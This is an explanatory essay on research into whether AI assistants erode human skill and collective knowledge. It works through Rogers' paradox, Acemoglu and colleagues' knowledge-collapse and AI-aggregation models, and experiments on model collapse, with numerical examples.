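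*The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, treats the outages as evidence that the system did not make workers less skilled. This is a reasonable conclusion about speed. However, outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and the chats that came in during them may have been unusual. The researchers could measure how long each chat lasted but not whether the customer's problem was solved, so an agent who had learned to end conversations quickly would look as skilled as one who had learned to solve problems.

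### Loss, missed learning and the passing of time

The studies differ in what they compare people with, and this determines which kind of harm they can detect.

| | Main comparison | Unaided performance | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | People without AI | Lower | About 15 minutes |
| Bastani and colleagues, open chatbot | Pupils without AI | Lower | Exam in the same session as practice |
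| Rani and colleagues, start of session | The same people earlier | No significant change | 4 weeks |
| Budzyń and colleagues | The same doctors earlier | Lower | 6 months |
| Pedersen and colleagues | The same doctors earlier | No significant change | 3½ years |
| Okumura and colleagues | The same doctors earlier | No decline | 3 years |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | The same agents earlier | Faster | Several months |

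The two sets of randomized experiments at the top are the best evidence that AI caused a difference. They show that people who could get answers on demand did worse afterwards than people who had practised. In the Turkish school, the most natural interpretation is that pupils who had answers on demand failed to gain skill, because they were there to learn and the others learned more. The adults doing fractions may have done worse because of both missed practice and lower effort.

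Only the Polish study reports a significant fall in a skill that people had before they used AI and still used at work. It had no comparison group, and two longer studies of the same skill found no fall. The evidence that AI makes people lose a skill is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it can keep them from learning one.

That may partly reflect who took part. Most of the doctors and customer-service agents still did the whole job themselves, with a machine making suggestions, so they kept practising. A polyp detector marks a spot on a screen, but the doctor still has to steer the camera and decide what the spot is. Someone who hands an entire essay to a chatbot gets no such practice. The two studies that cover three years or more are both about polyp detectors, so they offer little reassurance about essay writing.

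The longest of these studies on chatbots that do the whole task lasted four weeks and had 67 participants. Liu and colleagues worry that the effect reinforces itself, since each use makes unaided work feel harder and the next use more tempting. If they are right, a gap of 6 points after ten minutes could grow large after a year. If people are merely impatient for a while after losing the assistant, the gap may be gone by the next morning. Retesting the same people a day later would be an easy way to start finding out.

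## Two models of why people stop working things out for themselves

Liu and colleagues could measure how hard one person tries after ten minutes with an assistant, but they could not measure what happens when a whole population tries less. That is difficult to test because a discovery also helps everyone who copies it, and the loss from one person giving up is too small to notice. Researchers have instead used two mathematical models to study the consequences. In the basic versions of these models, people stay as capable as they were and do whatever benefits them most, yet the population can end up knowing less or no better off.

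### Free copying that benefits nobody

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers compared two ways of finding out what works. An individual learner tries things out, which takes effort but gives up-to-date information. A social learner copies a random member of the previous generation, which takes no effort but is useful only if that person was right and the world hasn't changed since.

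In one example, farmers choose a crop each year, and the best crop changes in one year out of ten. A farmer who experiments finds the best crop 66 percent of the time. The best crop is worth 1 and the experiment costs 0.2, so experimenting earns 0.66 − 0.20 = 0.46 on average.

If everyone else experiments, the first farmer to copy a neighbour is right 0.66 × 0.9 = 59 percent of the time. She spends nothing on experimenting, so she earns 0.59, which gives others a reason to copy too. The table shows the long-run result as more farmers copy.

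| Farmers who experiment | Experimenter earns | Copier earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Half | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| About a quarter | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| One in ten | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The farmers as a group would earn the most if about half of them experimented. But copiers would then earn more than experimenters, so experimenters keep switching until only about a quarter of the farmers still experiment. At that point copiers also earn 0.46, so nobody has a reason to switch. Everyone earns what they would have earned if copying had been impossible, which is Rogers' paradox.

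The farmers also know less than before. Only 51 percent now grow the best crop, down from 66 percent. The money they save on experiments exactly makes up for the worse harvests. If the best crop changed only one year in a hundred, about 2 percent of the farmers would do all the experimenting, and everyone would still earn 0.46.

A simulation in *The forces at hand* (2026) shows the same conflict between what is good for one individual and what is good for all. In a mixed population, the quarter of individuals who paid most attention to others had slightly higher fitness than the quarter who paid least (19.93 versus 19.69 units). But a population whose members all relied fully on others scored three units lower than one whose members ignored each other, because with nobody guessing independently, there was nothing new to pass on.

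### An AI that learns from everyone

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI system to a simulation of 1,000 people. Learning alone again succeeds 66 percent of the time, but it carries a penalty of only 0.05, and the world changes at one step in a hundred. People whose behavior suits the current world have a 93 percent chance of surviving to the next step, against 85 percent for everyone else, and newcomers inherit the survivors' way of learning. When everybody learns alone, in the long run about 58 percent of people behave in a way that suits the current world.

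The AI updates at every step to match the average of what the population knows, and anyone can consult it without penalty. The long-run share of adapted people is still 58 percent. It stayed there even when Collins and colleagues raised the penalty for copying other people or made copying them less reliable, so that the AI was the better source by comparison. The AI can only pass on what people have found out, and fewer people find things out for themselves because the AI is so convenient.

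Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, applies the same reasoning to language models that learn from text by people who also consult them. People ask the model instead of finding things out themselves until its answers are worth no more to them than finding out on their own. The effort of finding things out therefore determines how reliable the model is in the long run, and somebody must always make that effort.

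Le also trained chains of language models on 2,000 fictional facts that changed at a set rate, with each model learning partly from the previous model's output. The faster the facts changed, the more often the models gave outdated answers. Models that started from their predecessor's internal settings remembered more facts when the facts stayed the same, but repeated more outdated ones when they changed.

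AI replaces less human work on tasks that few people would do without it. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) therefore gives people a third option, not doing the task at all. Whether AI harms people then depends on how strong their reason was to do the task without AI, and on how badly AI models degrade when they learn from AI-written text.

### Which strategies escape the paradox

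Collins and colleagues tried several changes to how people use the AI and how the AI learns.

| Strategy | Long-run effect on what the population knows |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to consult the AI before seeing its answer | None, although people use the AI much less |
| Consulting the AI, then learning alone if its answer fails | Higher |
| Updating the AI more often | Little effect beyond a point, but very rare updates do harm |
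| Letting the AI investigate the world itself | Much higher if it learns cheaply and well, lower if it often fails and people don't check |

The first result is that using an assistant only when it is likely to outperform them helps people individually but leaves the population no better off. This is surprising because the strategy sounds sensible. However, people still consult the AI whenever it is likely to do better, which is what causes the paradox.

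The second strategy works because a farmer who copies the wrong crop then tries to learn the right one. If all the farmers copy first, can see at once whether the crop is right, and experiment only if it is wrong, 95 percent of them grow the best crop in the long run. They earn 0.92 on average, twice as much as before.

This assumes that checking is free, as it is in the simulation by Collins and colleagues. When 95 percent of the farmers are right, an unchecked copy is right 86 percent of the time. Checking helps only in the other 14 percent of cases, where an experiment earns 0.46, so a check adds less than 0.07 to a farmer's earnings on average. If a check costs 0.10, some farmers will stop checking. Outdated crops then become more common until a check is worth 0.10 again. At that point, about six in ten farmers still check, and everyone earns 0.78. If a check costs 0.25, copying no longer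 has any benefit.

Checking is therefore a good solution where it is easy, but people have less reason to check as their source becomes more reliable. Even when checking is easy, people don't always do it, as Shaw and Nave found with their reflection problems.

Having more than one AI does not solve the problem by itself. Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, ran a version with several AI systems, and the baseline stayed at about 0.578. The population did better once a program directed each learner to a suitable source. They also prove that directing learners this way helps only if the sources differ in accuracy or cost.

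In a more pessimistic version of their simulation, Collins and colleagues assumed that each consultation of the AI multiplies a person's chance of learning alone by 0.9. After ten consultations, a 66 percent chance would fall to 23 percent. The population then knew less in the long run than if people had checked the AI's answers without losing any ability. Most of this loss was avoided when people could also learn from one another, even though doing so carried a larger penalty in the model, because they gradually came to prefer learning from others, which didn't reduce their ability. The 10 percent loss per use is an assumption, though, and far larger than any loss Liu and colleagues or Budzyń and colleagues measured.

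### General and personal knowledge

Rogers' farmers all need the same piece of information, so one farmer's discovery can replace another's. For many decisions, people also need to know something about their own case. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) builds its model around the difference between these two kinds of information.

General knowledge, such as a doctor's understanding of how diseases work, is useful to everyone but goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. Personal knowledge ("context-specific" in the paper) concerns a single case, such as one patient's symptoms. The two are complements, meaning that each is worth more when combined with the other. In the model, personal knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge, since a doctor who knows a patient's symptoms but not how diseases work can't treat the patient.

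The same effort produces both kinds of knowledge. A doctor who works through a puzzling case learns what is wrong with her patient and also adds a little to medical knowledge. She benefits from the diagnosis, but her contribution to medicine mostly helps other doctors, so it doesn't affect how hard she tries.

In the model, AI gives advice on the individual case, and AI precision measures how accurate that advice is. The basic version assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, though Acemoglu and colleagues later relax this assumption.

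Finally, the population lives on islands of equal size. The people on each island pool the general knowledge their efforts produce and pass it on to the island's next generation. Island size therefore represents how widely people share discoveries. For example, a profession that publishes its findings is one large island, while ten firms that keep their findings secret are ten small ones.

### The effort condition and the law of motion

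Both kinds of knowledge take the form of a guess about a number, and a guess succeeds if it falls within one unit of the truth. The precision of a guess is one divided by the variance of its error. A guess with precision 1 succeeds 68 percent of the time, and one with precision 4 succeeds 95 percent of the time.

People choose the effort at which a little more would cost as much as it gains. In slightly simplified notation, that is where

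D × G(X) × a × g(s + ae + τ) = e^(α−1).

General knowledge then changes from one generation to the next according to

1/X(next) = 1/(X + bIe) + d.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| e | Effort per person, which costs e^α/α |
| X | General knowledge, as the precision of the shared guess |
| τ | AI precision |
| I | Island size |
| s | Precision of what people know about their own case without effort or AI |
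| a, b | Personal and general precision that a unit of effort produces |
| D | Value of getting the personal part right as well as the general part |
| d | How much the world drifts in a generation |
| α | How steeply the cost of effort rises (always above 1) |
| G(p) | Chance that a guess with precision p succeeds |
| g(p) | How much that chance rises with a little more precision |

The first equation includes G(X) because personal knowledge is useful only when the general part is right too, so more general knowledge encourages effort. AI precision enters through g, which shrinks as precision grows. Someone who already has an accurate recommendation gains little by improving on it, so AI discourages effort.

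The second equation is easier to read in terms of uncertainty, which is 1/X. Everyone's effort on the island adds bIe to general knowledge and so reduces uncertainty. The world's drift then adds d to uncertainty, so without new effort it grows by d in every generation.

### What better advice does to effort

To see the size of the effect, we can set all the constants to 1, make the cost of effort quadratic (α = 2) and assume for now that general knowledge is complete, so G(X) = 1. The effort condition then becomes g(1 + e + τ) = e.

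| AI precision | Success on the personal part | Effort | Pooling needed to keep the same flow of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 0.20 | – |
| 3 | 96% | 0.027 | 7.5 times wider |
| 6 | 99% | 0.0045 | 44 times wider |

With an AI of precision 3, people succeed far more often and make about an eighth of the effort. They are right to cut back, because an effort of 0.20 would now raise a person's chance of success by only half a percentage point. That would add about 0.005 to her payoff, while the effort itself would subtract 0.02.

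The flow of new general knowledge depends on island size, the number of people who pool their discoveries, multiplied by effort. Keeping the flow constant would require an island 7.5 times as large. Raising precision from 3 to 6 adds only 3 or 4 points to anyone's success and cuts the flow by a further five sixths. In this model, the most accurate advice does the most harm because it adds little for people who are already nearly always right and removes most of their remaining reason to investigate.

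General knowledge is actually incomplete, and it falls when people contribute less to it, so the effort condition and the law of motion must both hold at once. The next table keeps all the constants at 1, including the world's drift, and shows the long-run chance that a person gets both parts right.

| Island size | No AI | AI precision 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 20% |
| 10 | 41% | 38% |
| 100 | 48% | 57% |

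On the smallest island, the AI makes people worse off in the long run, although it raises their success on the personal part from 70 to 95 percent. Their chance of getting the general part right falls from 39 to 21 percent, because each generation inherits less and has less reason to try. On the largest island, enough people still contribute for the AI's advice to be worth having. The units are arbitrary, so these results can't be used to estimate how large a real profession would have to be. They do show that the same AI can harm one population and help another that differs only in how widely people share.

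### When general knowledge disappears altogether

General knowledge shrinks in these examples but never vanishes. What Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse requires people's effort to be much more sensitive to its rewards. This sensitivity is the elasticity of effort, which here equals 1/(α − 1). With an elasticity of 4, a 1% cut in the reward for effort reduces effort by about 4%. Collapse can become self-sustaining only when the elasticity is above 4, and with quadratic costs it is 1.

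The threshold comes from comparing the effort needed to keep a small stock of knowledge from disappearing with the effort people make. Suppose general knowledge is already close to zero and then halves.

- The effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter, because the required effort is proportional to X².
- The reward for effort falls to about 71 percent, because G(X) is proportional to the square root of X when X is small.
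- If the elasticity is 1, effort also falls to 71 percent, which is more than enough, and knowledge recovers.
- If the elasticity is 6, effort falls to 0.71⁶, or an eighth. That is too little, so knowledge falls further and the reward falls with it.

Two lasting outcomes are possible if people could have sustained general knowledge without AI, elasticity is above 4, and AI precision is below a certain threshold. A population that starts with general knowledge above a tipping point keeps a high level of it, and one that starts below that point loses it all. More precise AI raises the tipping point. Once AI precision passes the threshold, every population ends up with no general knowledge, so nobody can use the AI's personal advice, even though it is still accurate.

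The change at the threshold is abrupt. Just below it, a population can still have substantial general knowledge, so the change may be hard to predict from the level of knowledge alone.

### What the two models imply about connectivity

Greater connectivity didn't help Rogers' farmers, because other people's discoveries gave them a reason to stop making their own. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, however, wider pooling always makes people better off in the long run. It directly adds to general knowledge, which in turn makes effort more worthwhile. It also lowers the tipping point and raises the AI precision that a population can tolerate.

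A shared assistant's effect on discovery therefore depends on what people get from it. Passing general discoveries between people helps, whereas accurate advice about a person's own case discourages discovery. One assistant may do both. Telling a doctor what thousands of other doctors have learned makes the island bigger, and diagnosing her patient raises AI precision.

Acemoglu and colleagues examined an AI that does both at once. General knowledge still shrinks towards zero as the AI becomes more and more accurate, unless pooling grows fast enough with accuracy. With quadratic costs, pooling would eventually have to grow by more than 65 percent for each extra unit of precision, because people's effort falls roughly exponentially as the AI's precision rises. Their model also assumes that pooling loses no information and introduces no errors, unlike models where an AI averages people's beliefs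 and feeds the result back to them.

The more favourable view of connections assumes that knowing more about the world in general makes people try harder on their own cases. This is plausible for doctors, who can learn much more from a symptom when they understand the disease. But it won't hold everywhere. Players in Derex and Boyd's safe-box game put less thought into each example when others supplied solutions. A solution to the same box replaces a player's own work, as in Rogers' model, while a principle that helps with a different box may encourage that work.

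### The proposal to limit accuracy

Because very accurate advice does harm in the model, Acemoglu and colleagues consider having a regulator add random noise to the AI's recommendations, which they call garbling. They derive the best garbling policy, among those that eventually stop changing, for when effort is elastic enough that general knowledge can collapse. The regulator first suppresses the AI's personal advice completely, so that people have to learn for themselves and general knowledge recovers. It then allows the advice again but permanently caps its precision at the level that maximises long-run welfare. If general knowledge is still high, the first phase is unnecessary.

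The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for a general audience, describes these phases as a temporary moratorium and a permanent cap at a "sweet spot" of accuracy. It also recommends looking at other ways to reduce reliance on AI.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider a general cap on AI accuracy politically infeasible. No company wants to make its product worse, and a country that leads in AI has little interest in a treaty that would remove its lead. Accuracy also has many dimensions, so inspectors would struggle to define it, let alone verify it abroad. They think rules for particular professions are more realistic.

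The diagnosis can be right even if it lacks political support. If the damage falls on everyone else, we would expect companies to be unwilling to act alone. A bigger problem is that nobody knows where to set the cap. In the worked example, banning the AI would raise long-run success from 20 to 27 percent on the smallest island and lower it from 57 to 48 percent on the largest. A regulator who misjudged how widely a profession shares its knowledge could cause the harm the policy is meant to prevent. In the meantime, deliberately worse medical advice would harm the people who received it.

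Wider pooling carries no such risk in the model. Kallel and El Louadi prefer it partly for that reason, and so does the economist Thiemo Fetzer. He accepts the mechanism in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop* and thinks markets make it worse, because they pay for private predictions and reward hardly anyone for checking claims or reasoning in public. He wants universities, public agencies and communities to check and share knowledge.

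### Is effort that elastic?

Collapse depends on effort having an elasticity above 4 with respect to its reward, but Kallel and El Louadi point out that Acemoglu and colleagues never measure this elasticity. A value of 4 is a strong response, since a 10 percent fall in the reward for effort would cut effort by about a third. Kallel and El Louadi expect the elasticity to vary a great deal between occupations, because doctors and engineers also have to think about licences, reputations and lawsuits.

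Acemoglu and colleagues agree that standards such as a minimum number of years of medical training make effort less elastic. A low elasticity rules out the trap, but general knowledge still declines as AI becomes more accurate, and past some point people become worse off. This happened on the smallest island in the worked example, with an elasticity of only 1. The model therefore supports the prediction of erosion much better than the prediction of collapse, which has attracted more attention.

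There is some evidence that people now share less in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. When a programmer solves a problem in a private chat, other programmers can't find the solution. However, programmers may be doing the same reasoning elsewhere, such as in a company's internal documents. The fall in questions also doesn't measure how much effort anyone made, so we can't use it to estimate the missing elasticity.

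Kallel and El Louadi suggest studying firms or teams that introduce AI assistants at different times and counting public contributions before and after. They also propose testing whether AI recommendations get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. The second study would be a good test of their simplified version, in which the AI relies on the common stock of knowledge, but a weaker test of the original model, which holds AI precision constant even as general knowledge disappears.

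Another of their objections is that people may use the time they save to work on harder problems and publish what they find. The customer-support agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study resolved more problems per hour with an assistant, though that was private work for one company. The basic model leaves out this possibility because learning about one's own case and adding to general knowledge always go together in it. Acemoglu and colleagues loosen this link in an extension. If a given cut in personal effort reduces the public contribution by only half as much in percentage terms, collapse requires an elasticity above 8 instead of 4. But they still don't let people choose public discovery as a separate activity, which is the possibility most relevant to this objection.

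### Other motives and older generations

People in the model learn only to make better decisions about their own cases. In *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge*, neosimbionte objects that human beings "do not learn only because it is efficient". Someone may study stars or old languages out of curiosity, and an AI that answers personal questions perfectly doesn't make that less enjoyable.

The scholar Hollis Robbins makes a more specific version of this point in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*. Robbins notes that everyone in the model is identical and lives for a single period, whereas real generations overlap. Robbins compares experienced experts to grandmothers, who in human evolution helped their families survive long after having children of their own. Such experts train apprentices, write textbooks and correct mistakes because they care about their successors or their reputation, and AI advice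 doesn't remove those motives.

In the model, the experts add a steady amount to general knowledge in every generation, whatever everyone else does. Knowledge therefore cannot stay at zero, because a population that had lost it all would start to accumulate it again. Robbins is right that even a small group of such experts changes the result. The trap of total collapse depends on the false assumption that nobody contributes for other reasons.

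But removing the trap doesn't prevent a large loss. Acemoglu and colleagues show that even with a steady contribution from outside, the lowest and highest long-run levels of general knowledge both fall as AI becomes more accurate. The contribution from older experts may not stay steady. Today's experts spent decades on cases that no AI could solve for them. If beginners now hand over those cases to AI, there will be fewer such experts in thirty years, whatever their motives. Acemoglu and colleagues cite work by the economist Enrique Ide on the danger that beginners will no longer pick up their seniors' unwritten knowledge when firms automate entry-level tasks.

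### When AI makes the discoveries

Kallel and El Louadi think the model's most vulnerable assumption is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Their counterexample is AlphaFold, an AI system whose protein structure predictions are available to every biologist.

Acemoglu and colleagues do cover this case in an extension on what they call synthetic data, meaning information that AI generates without human effort. It adds a fixed amount, t, to general knowledge in every generation, so the law of motion becomes

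1/X(next) = 1/(X + bIe + t) + d.

As with the older experts, general knowledge can no longer fall to zero. More synthetic data raises it and encourages people to make more effort themselves, but more accurate personal advice still lowers general knowledge.

On the smallest island, people added about 0.086 units of precision in each generation before the AI arrived, and with an AI of precision 3 they add less than 0.006. If the AI itself added 0.012 units, about a seventh of what people used to add, the long-run chance of getting both parts right would return to 27 percent. If it added 0.075 units, general knowledge would return to its old level, and the chance would rise to 37 percent. In this example, an AI that also makes discoveries can leave people better off well before it replaces everything they used to discover.

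AI already adds to general knowledge in mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, May 2026, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*). In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, October 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). These results are available to every mathematician, so a model in which only people produce general knowledge no longer describes the field.

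Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof. Acemoglu and colleagues expect synthetic data to help most where such checks exist, as in games and formal proofs, and much less where verification is slow or expensive. To find out whether a new way of teaching fractions works or a change in sentencing reduces crime, people have to try it and wait, because no program can confirm the result. In those fields general knowledge still depends mainly on human effort, and the objection is much weaker.

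Even in mathematics, a proof can be published without giving people knowledge they can use. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding (Terence Tao and colleagues, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). In the model, general knowledge is valuable because people can combine it with what they know about their own cases. A thousand correct proofs that nobody has studied would add little to that value unless an AI also did the combining.

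## One assistant for everyone or one for each community

In the knowledge-collapse model, people pool what they discover without losing or distorting any of it. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It studies an AI aggregator, a system that averages a population's beliefs and feeds the average back to that population. The paper compares a population that shares one aggregator with a population where each community has its own.

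People in this model start with an estimate and then only listen, without working anything out themselves. The results therefore concern how accurate a population's beliefs are, not how well anyone reasons. Everyone also ends up with the same belief, with or without AI, so the model can show which belief people come to share but not whether AI makes them more alike.

### Averaging with an AI in the loop

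Suppose people want to know what percentage of patients a drug helps. Each person starts with their own estimate, and all the estimates are equally reliable. Under the DeGroot rule, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, each person replaces their estimate in every round with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to. No new evidence arrives, and under mild conditions everyone settles on the same number.

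An AI aggregator adds a second source:

new belief = (1 − β) × (average of the beliefs the person listens to) + β × a

new a = ρ × a + (1 − ρ) × m

Here *a* is the AI's current output, and *m* is a weighted average of everyone's current beliefs, which stands for its training data.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Reliance (β) | Share of a person's new belief that comes from the AI |
| Training weights | How much each person's belief counts in *m* (they add up to 1) |
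| Persistence (ρ) | Share of its old output that the AI keeps each round, so low persistence means fast updating |
| Learning gap | Distance between the belief people settle on and the plain average of their first estimates |

Training weights can be unequal because some groups write more online, or because a developer deliberately gives some groups more weight.

In a simple example, two equal groups start with estimates of 0 and 10, and everyone listens equally to everyone. Without AI, they all settle at 5, so the learning gap is zero. The example then adds an AI with 80 percent of its training weight on the second group, and sets reliance and persistence both at one half. In the first round, people average only one another's beliefs, while the AI forms its first output from their original estimates. The two equations apply from the second round on.

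| Round | First group | Second group | AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | – |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 and after | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The population settles at 6.5, a learning gap of 1.5. The second group's first estimates now have 65 percent of the influence on the final belief, although the group is only half the population.

This error comes from the skewed training weights, not from fast updating. With equal weights, the AI would have put out 5 and changed nothing. Slower updating makes the error larger here because a slow AI keeps its skewed first output for longer. People settle at 7.5 with a persistence of 0.9 and at about 6.1 with a persistence of 0.1.

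### Why fast updating is hard to make safe

The main theorem is about populations with a majority and a minority, in which people listen mostly to their own group. Homophily is how many times more likely two people in the same group are to be connected than two people in different groups.

When the majority is twice the size of the minority and homophily is 41, members of the minority give the majority only about 5 percent of their attention, although it makes up two thirds of the population. Members of the majority give the minority about 1 percent. Without AI, the majority's first estimates have 79 percent of the influence, more than their fair share of 67 percent. An AI reduces the learning gap if it brings the majority's influence to between 54 and 79 percent.

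A developer is unlikely to know exactly how segregated a population is or which group will use the AI more. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for training weights that reduce the learning gap at every level of homophily within some range, and for every combination of reliance in the two groups. They prove that there is a threshold for persistence between 0 and 1. If persistence is below the threshold, meaning the AI updates faster, no range of training weights reduces the gap in all these cases. If persistence is above it, some range does. Their proof puts the threshold at one half or above, and assumes that the lowest homophily in the range is more than 2 times the ratio of the group sizes and the highest more than 20 times.

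Two extreme cases show the difficulty most clearly. This table gives the share of the training weight that the majority can have if the AI is to help, calculated from the paper's formulas for a homophily of 41.

| Persistence | The majority hardly uses the AI | Only the majority uses it, and relies on it almost completely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below 13% | Above 89% |
| 0.9 | Below 33% | Above 75% |
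| 0.98 | Below 61% | Above 61% |
| 0.99 | Below 69% | Above 58% |

If only the minority uses the AI, any training weight on the majority gives the majority a new way to influence the minority but not the reverse, so that weight has to be small. If only the majority uses it, the AI becomes the main way for the minority to influence the majority, and too much weight on the minority would let a third of the population dominate. At a persistence of 0.9, one case requires a training weight below 33 percent and the other requires one above 75 percent, so no single weight works for both. Some weights work for both only when persistence is above about 0.98, meaning the AI takes in less than 2 percent of current beliefs per round.

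If an AI updates slowly, its output stays close to its first summary of people's original, independent estimates. If it updates quickly, its output follows current beliefs, which each group's conversations and the AI's own earlier output have already shaped. The effect of a fast-updating AI therefore depends heavily on who listens to whom and who uses it, which the developer doesn't know.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that, for any one population whose connections and habits are known, some training weights help at any speed, so the theorem does not mean that fast AI always makes beliefs worse. The test is very demanding because it includes populations where one group relies on the AI almost completely and the other hardly at all. The threshold also depends a lot on segregation. In the example, it falls from about 0.98 to about 0.69 if the developer knows that homophily is exactly 5.

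All the evidence in this model arrives at the start, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to slow down retraining. An old summary therefore never goes out of date, and retraining slowly has no downside. In the simulation by Collins and colleagues, where the world kept changing, an AI that updated very rarely did harm. A round in the model also has no fixed length, so a company can't use "2 percent per round" to work out how many months to wait before it retrains.

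### Correcting for the majority can overshoot

If both groups rely on the AI equally, giving the majority too much weight in training always does harm. When the majority is twice the size of the minority, the AI increases the learning gap whenever the majority has more than 80 percent of the training weight, and the gap grows as the groups become more segregated.

One remedy is to give the minority extra weight. The next table shows what happens if the minority, a third of the population, gets 60 percent of the training weight, with reliance at 0.1 and persistence at 0.5. The majority's fair share of influence is still 67 percent.

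| Homophily | Majority's influence without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no segregation) | 67% | 62% |
| 5 | 76% | 66% |
| 41 | 79% | 53% |

The correction works very well at a homophily of 5. With no segregation there is nothing to correct, and in a highly segregated population the correction overshoots enough to leave people slightly worse off than they would be without the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally when the minority has more than half the weight and reliance is low enough. A developer who wants to represent a small community fairly therefore can't set its weight just by counting its members and adding a bonus.

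### Separate aggregators for separate topics

Some aggregators cover only one subject. The paper's examples include newspapers, professional bodies and AI models that train mainly on information from a particular community. To compare these with a single global AI, Acemoglu and colleagues set up two groups and two topics under the following conditions:

- Each group has first-hand, unbiased information about one topic and none about the other. On the topic it knows nothing about, it starts with a belief of zero.
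- Each local aggregator covers one topic and trains only on the beliefs of the group that is informed about it.
- Each group relies on its own topic's aggregator more than the other group does. Both groups may use both aggregators.
- A global aggregator handles the two topics separately, but with the same training weights and the same reliance for both.

Under these conditions, local aggregators bring people closer to the truth on both topics than having no aggregator, however fast the aggregators update. Replacing them with a single global aggregator makes learning worse on at least one topic.

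The table gives an example with a majority twice the size of the minority, a homophily of 5 and a persistence of 0.5. The majority is informed about topic 1 and the minority about topic 2. With local aggregators, reliance is 0.5 for the informed group and 0.2 for the other group. With a global aggregator, it is 0.5 for everyone. The learning gap is how far people fall short of the best estimate, as a percentage of that estimate's distance from zero.

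| | Gap on topic 1 | Gap on topic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No aggregator | 24% | 76% |
| Global, weighted by group size | 31% | 69% |
| Global, all weight on the majority | 7% | 93% |
| Two local aggregators | 8% | 28% |

In each of the first three rows, the gaps add up to 100 percent because the majority has the same influence on topic 2, where it knows nothing, as it has on topic 1. Any change in the weights that helps with one topic therefore hurts the other by the same amount. With local aggregators, the weights can differ between topics, so the two gaps always add up to less than 100 percent.

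"Worse in at least one dimension" means only that the global aggregator is worse than the local one on at least one topic. It can still be better on the other, as in the third row, where it is slightly better on topic 1. The claim doesn't imply that a global aggregator is worse than none, or that the difference is large.

The result also depends on what "global" means. A single language model trained on text about every subject may in effect give doctors more weight in medicine than in law, because doctors write much of the text about medicine and lawyers write much of the text about law. If so, the model is already partly a local aggregator, even though one company runs it. The theorem applies best to a system in which the same people dominate the training data on every subject.

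Another assumption exaggerates the benefit of local aggregators. In the model, people who know nothing about a topic start at zero, and others average that zero in as if it were evidence. The gap on topic 2 is so large without an aggregator because two thirds of the population are uninformed and others still count their zeros. Real people can say they don't know, and sensible listeners would then ignore them.

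The groups in this model are also communities of informed people, rather than like-minded people. A hospital's assistant trained on its doctors' case notes fits the conditions fairly well. An assistant trained on one political party's posts does not, because the party's members have no special knowledge of, say, inflation, and may all err in the same direction. In that case, giving each community its own assistant would keep its mistakes from being corrected.

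### Splitting the training data among more models

The model represents the AI's feedback into its own training data algebraically. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, ran such a feedback loop with real language models to test whether several models would resist model collapse better than one.

They began with copies of a small language model and Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The total amount of text was always the same, about 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In one version a single model trained on all of it. In the others, they divided the text into equal parts with no overlap and gave one part to each of 2, 4 or 16 models. Then they ran ten rounds:

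1. Each model trained on its share of the text.
2. Each model read passages from its original share and wrote a continuation of each.
3. The researchers pooled and shuffled everything the models had written, and divided it equally among them as the next round's training text.

After the first round, then, the models saw only text that they or the other models had written.

To measure the decline, Hodel and West tested every model on original Wikipedia text that none had trained on. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. For each number of models, they averaged perplexity over the models and over the rounds so far.

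A single model did best at first because it had all the data. It stayed ahead for up to three rounds with OPT-125M, one of the two small language models tested, and for two rounds with GPT-2. Over all ten rounds, four models did best. In a longer run with OPT-125M, the best number of models kept rising up to 20 rounds. These results are averages over the rounds, so the single model's early lead still raises its average at the end.

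Hodel and West also tested versions of the models nearly three times as large. A single large model deteriorated more than a single small one, and the best number of models over ten rounds rose to 16. With GPT-2, however, giving models of the same size more training data lowered the best number. The perplexities appear only in graphs, so the best number of models is easier to identify than the size of its advantage.

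They explain that splitting the text has two opposite effects. Each model learns less because it trains on less text, but it also specialises in its own part, so together the models preserve more of the variety in the original. The smaller amount of text matters more while the training text is still good, and specialisation matters more as the text gets worse.

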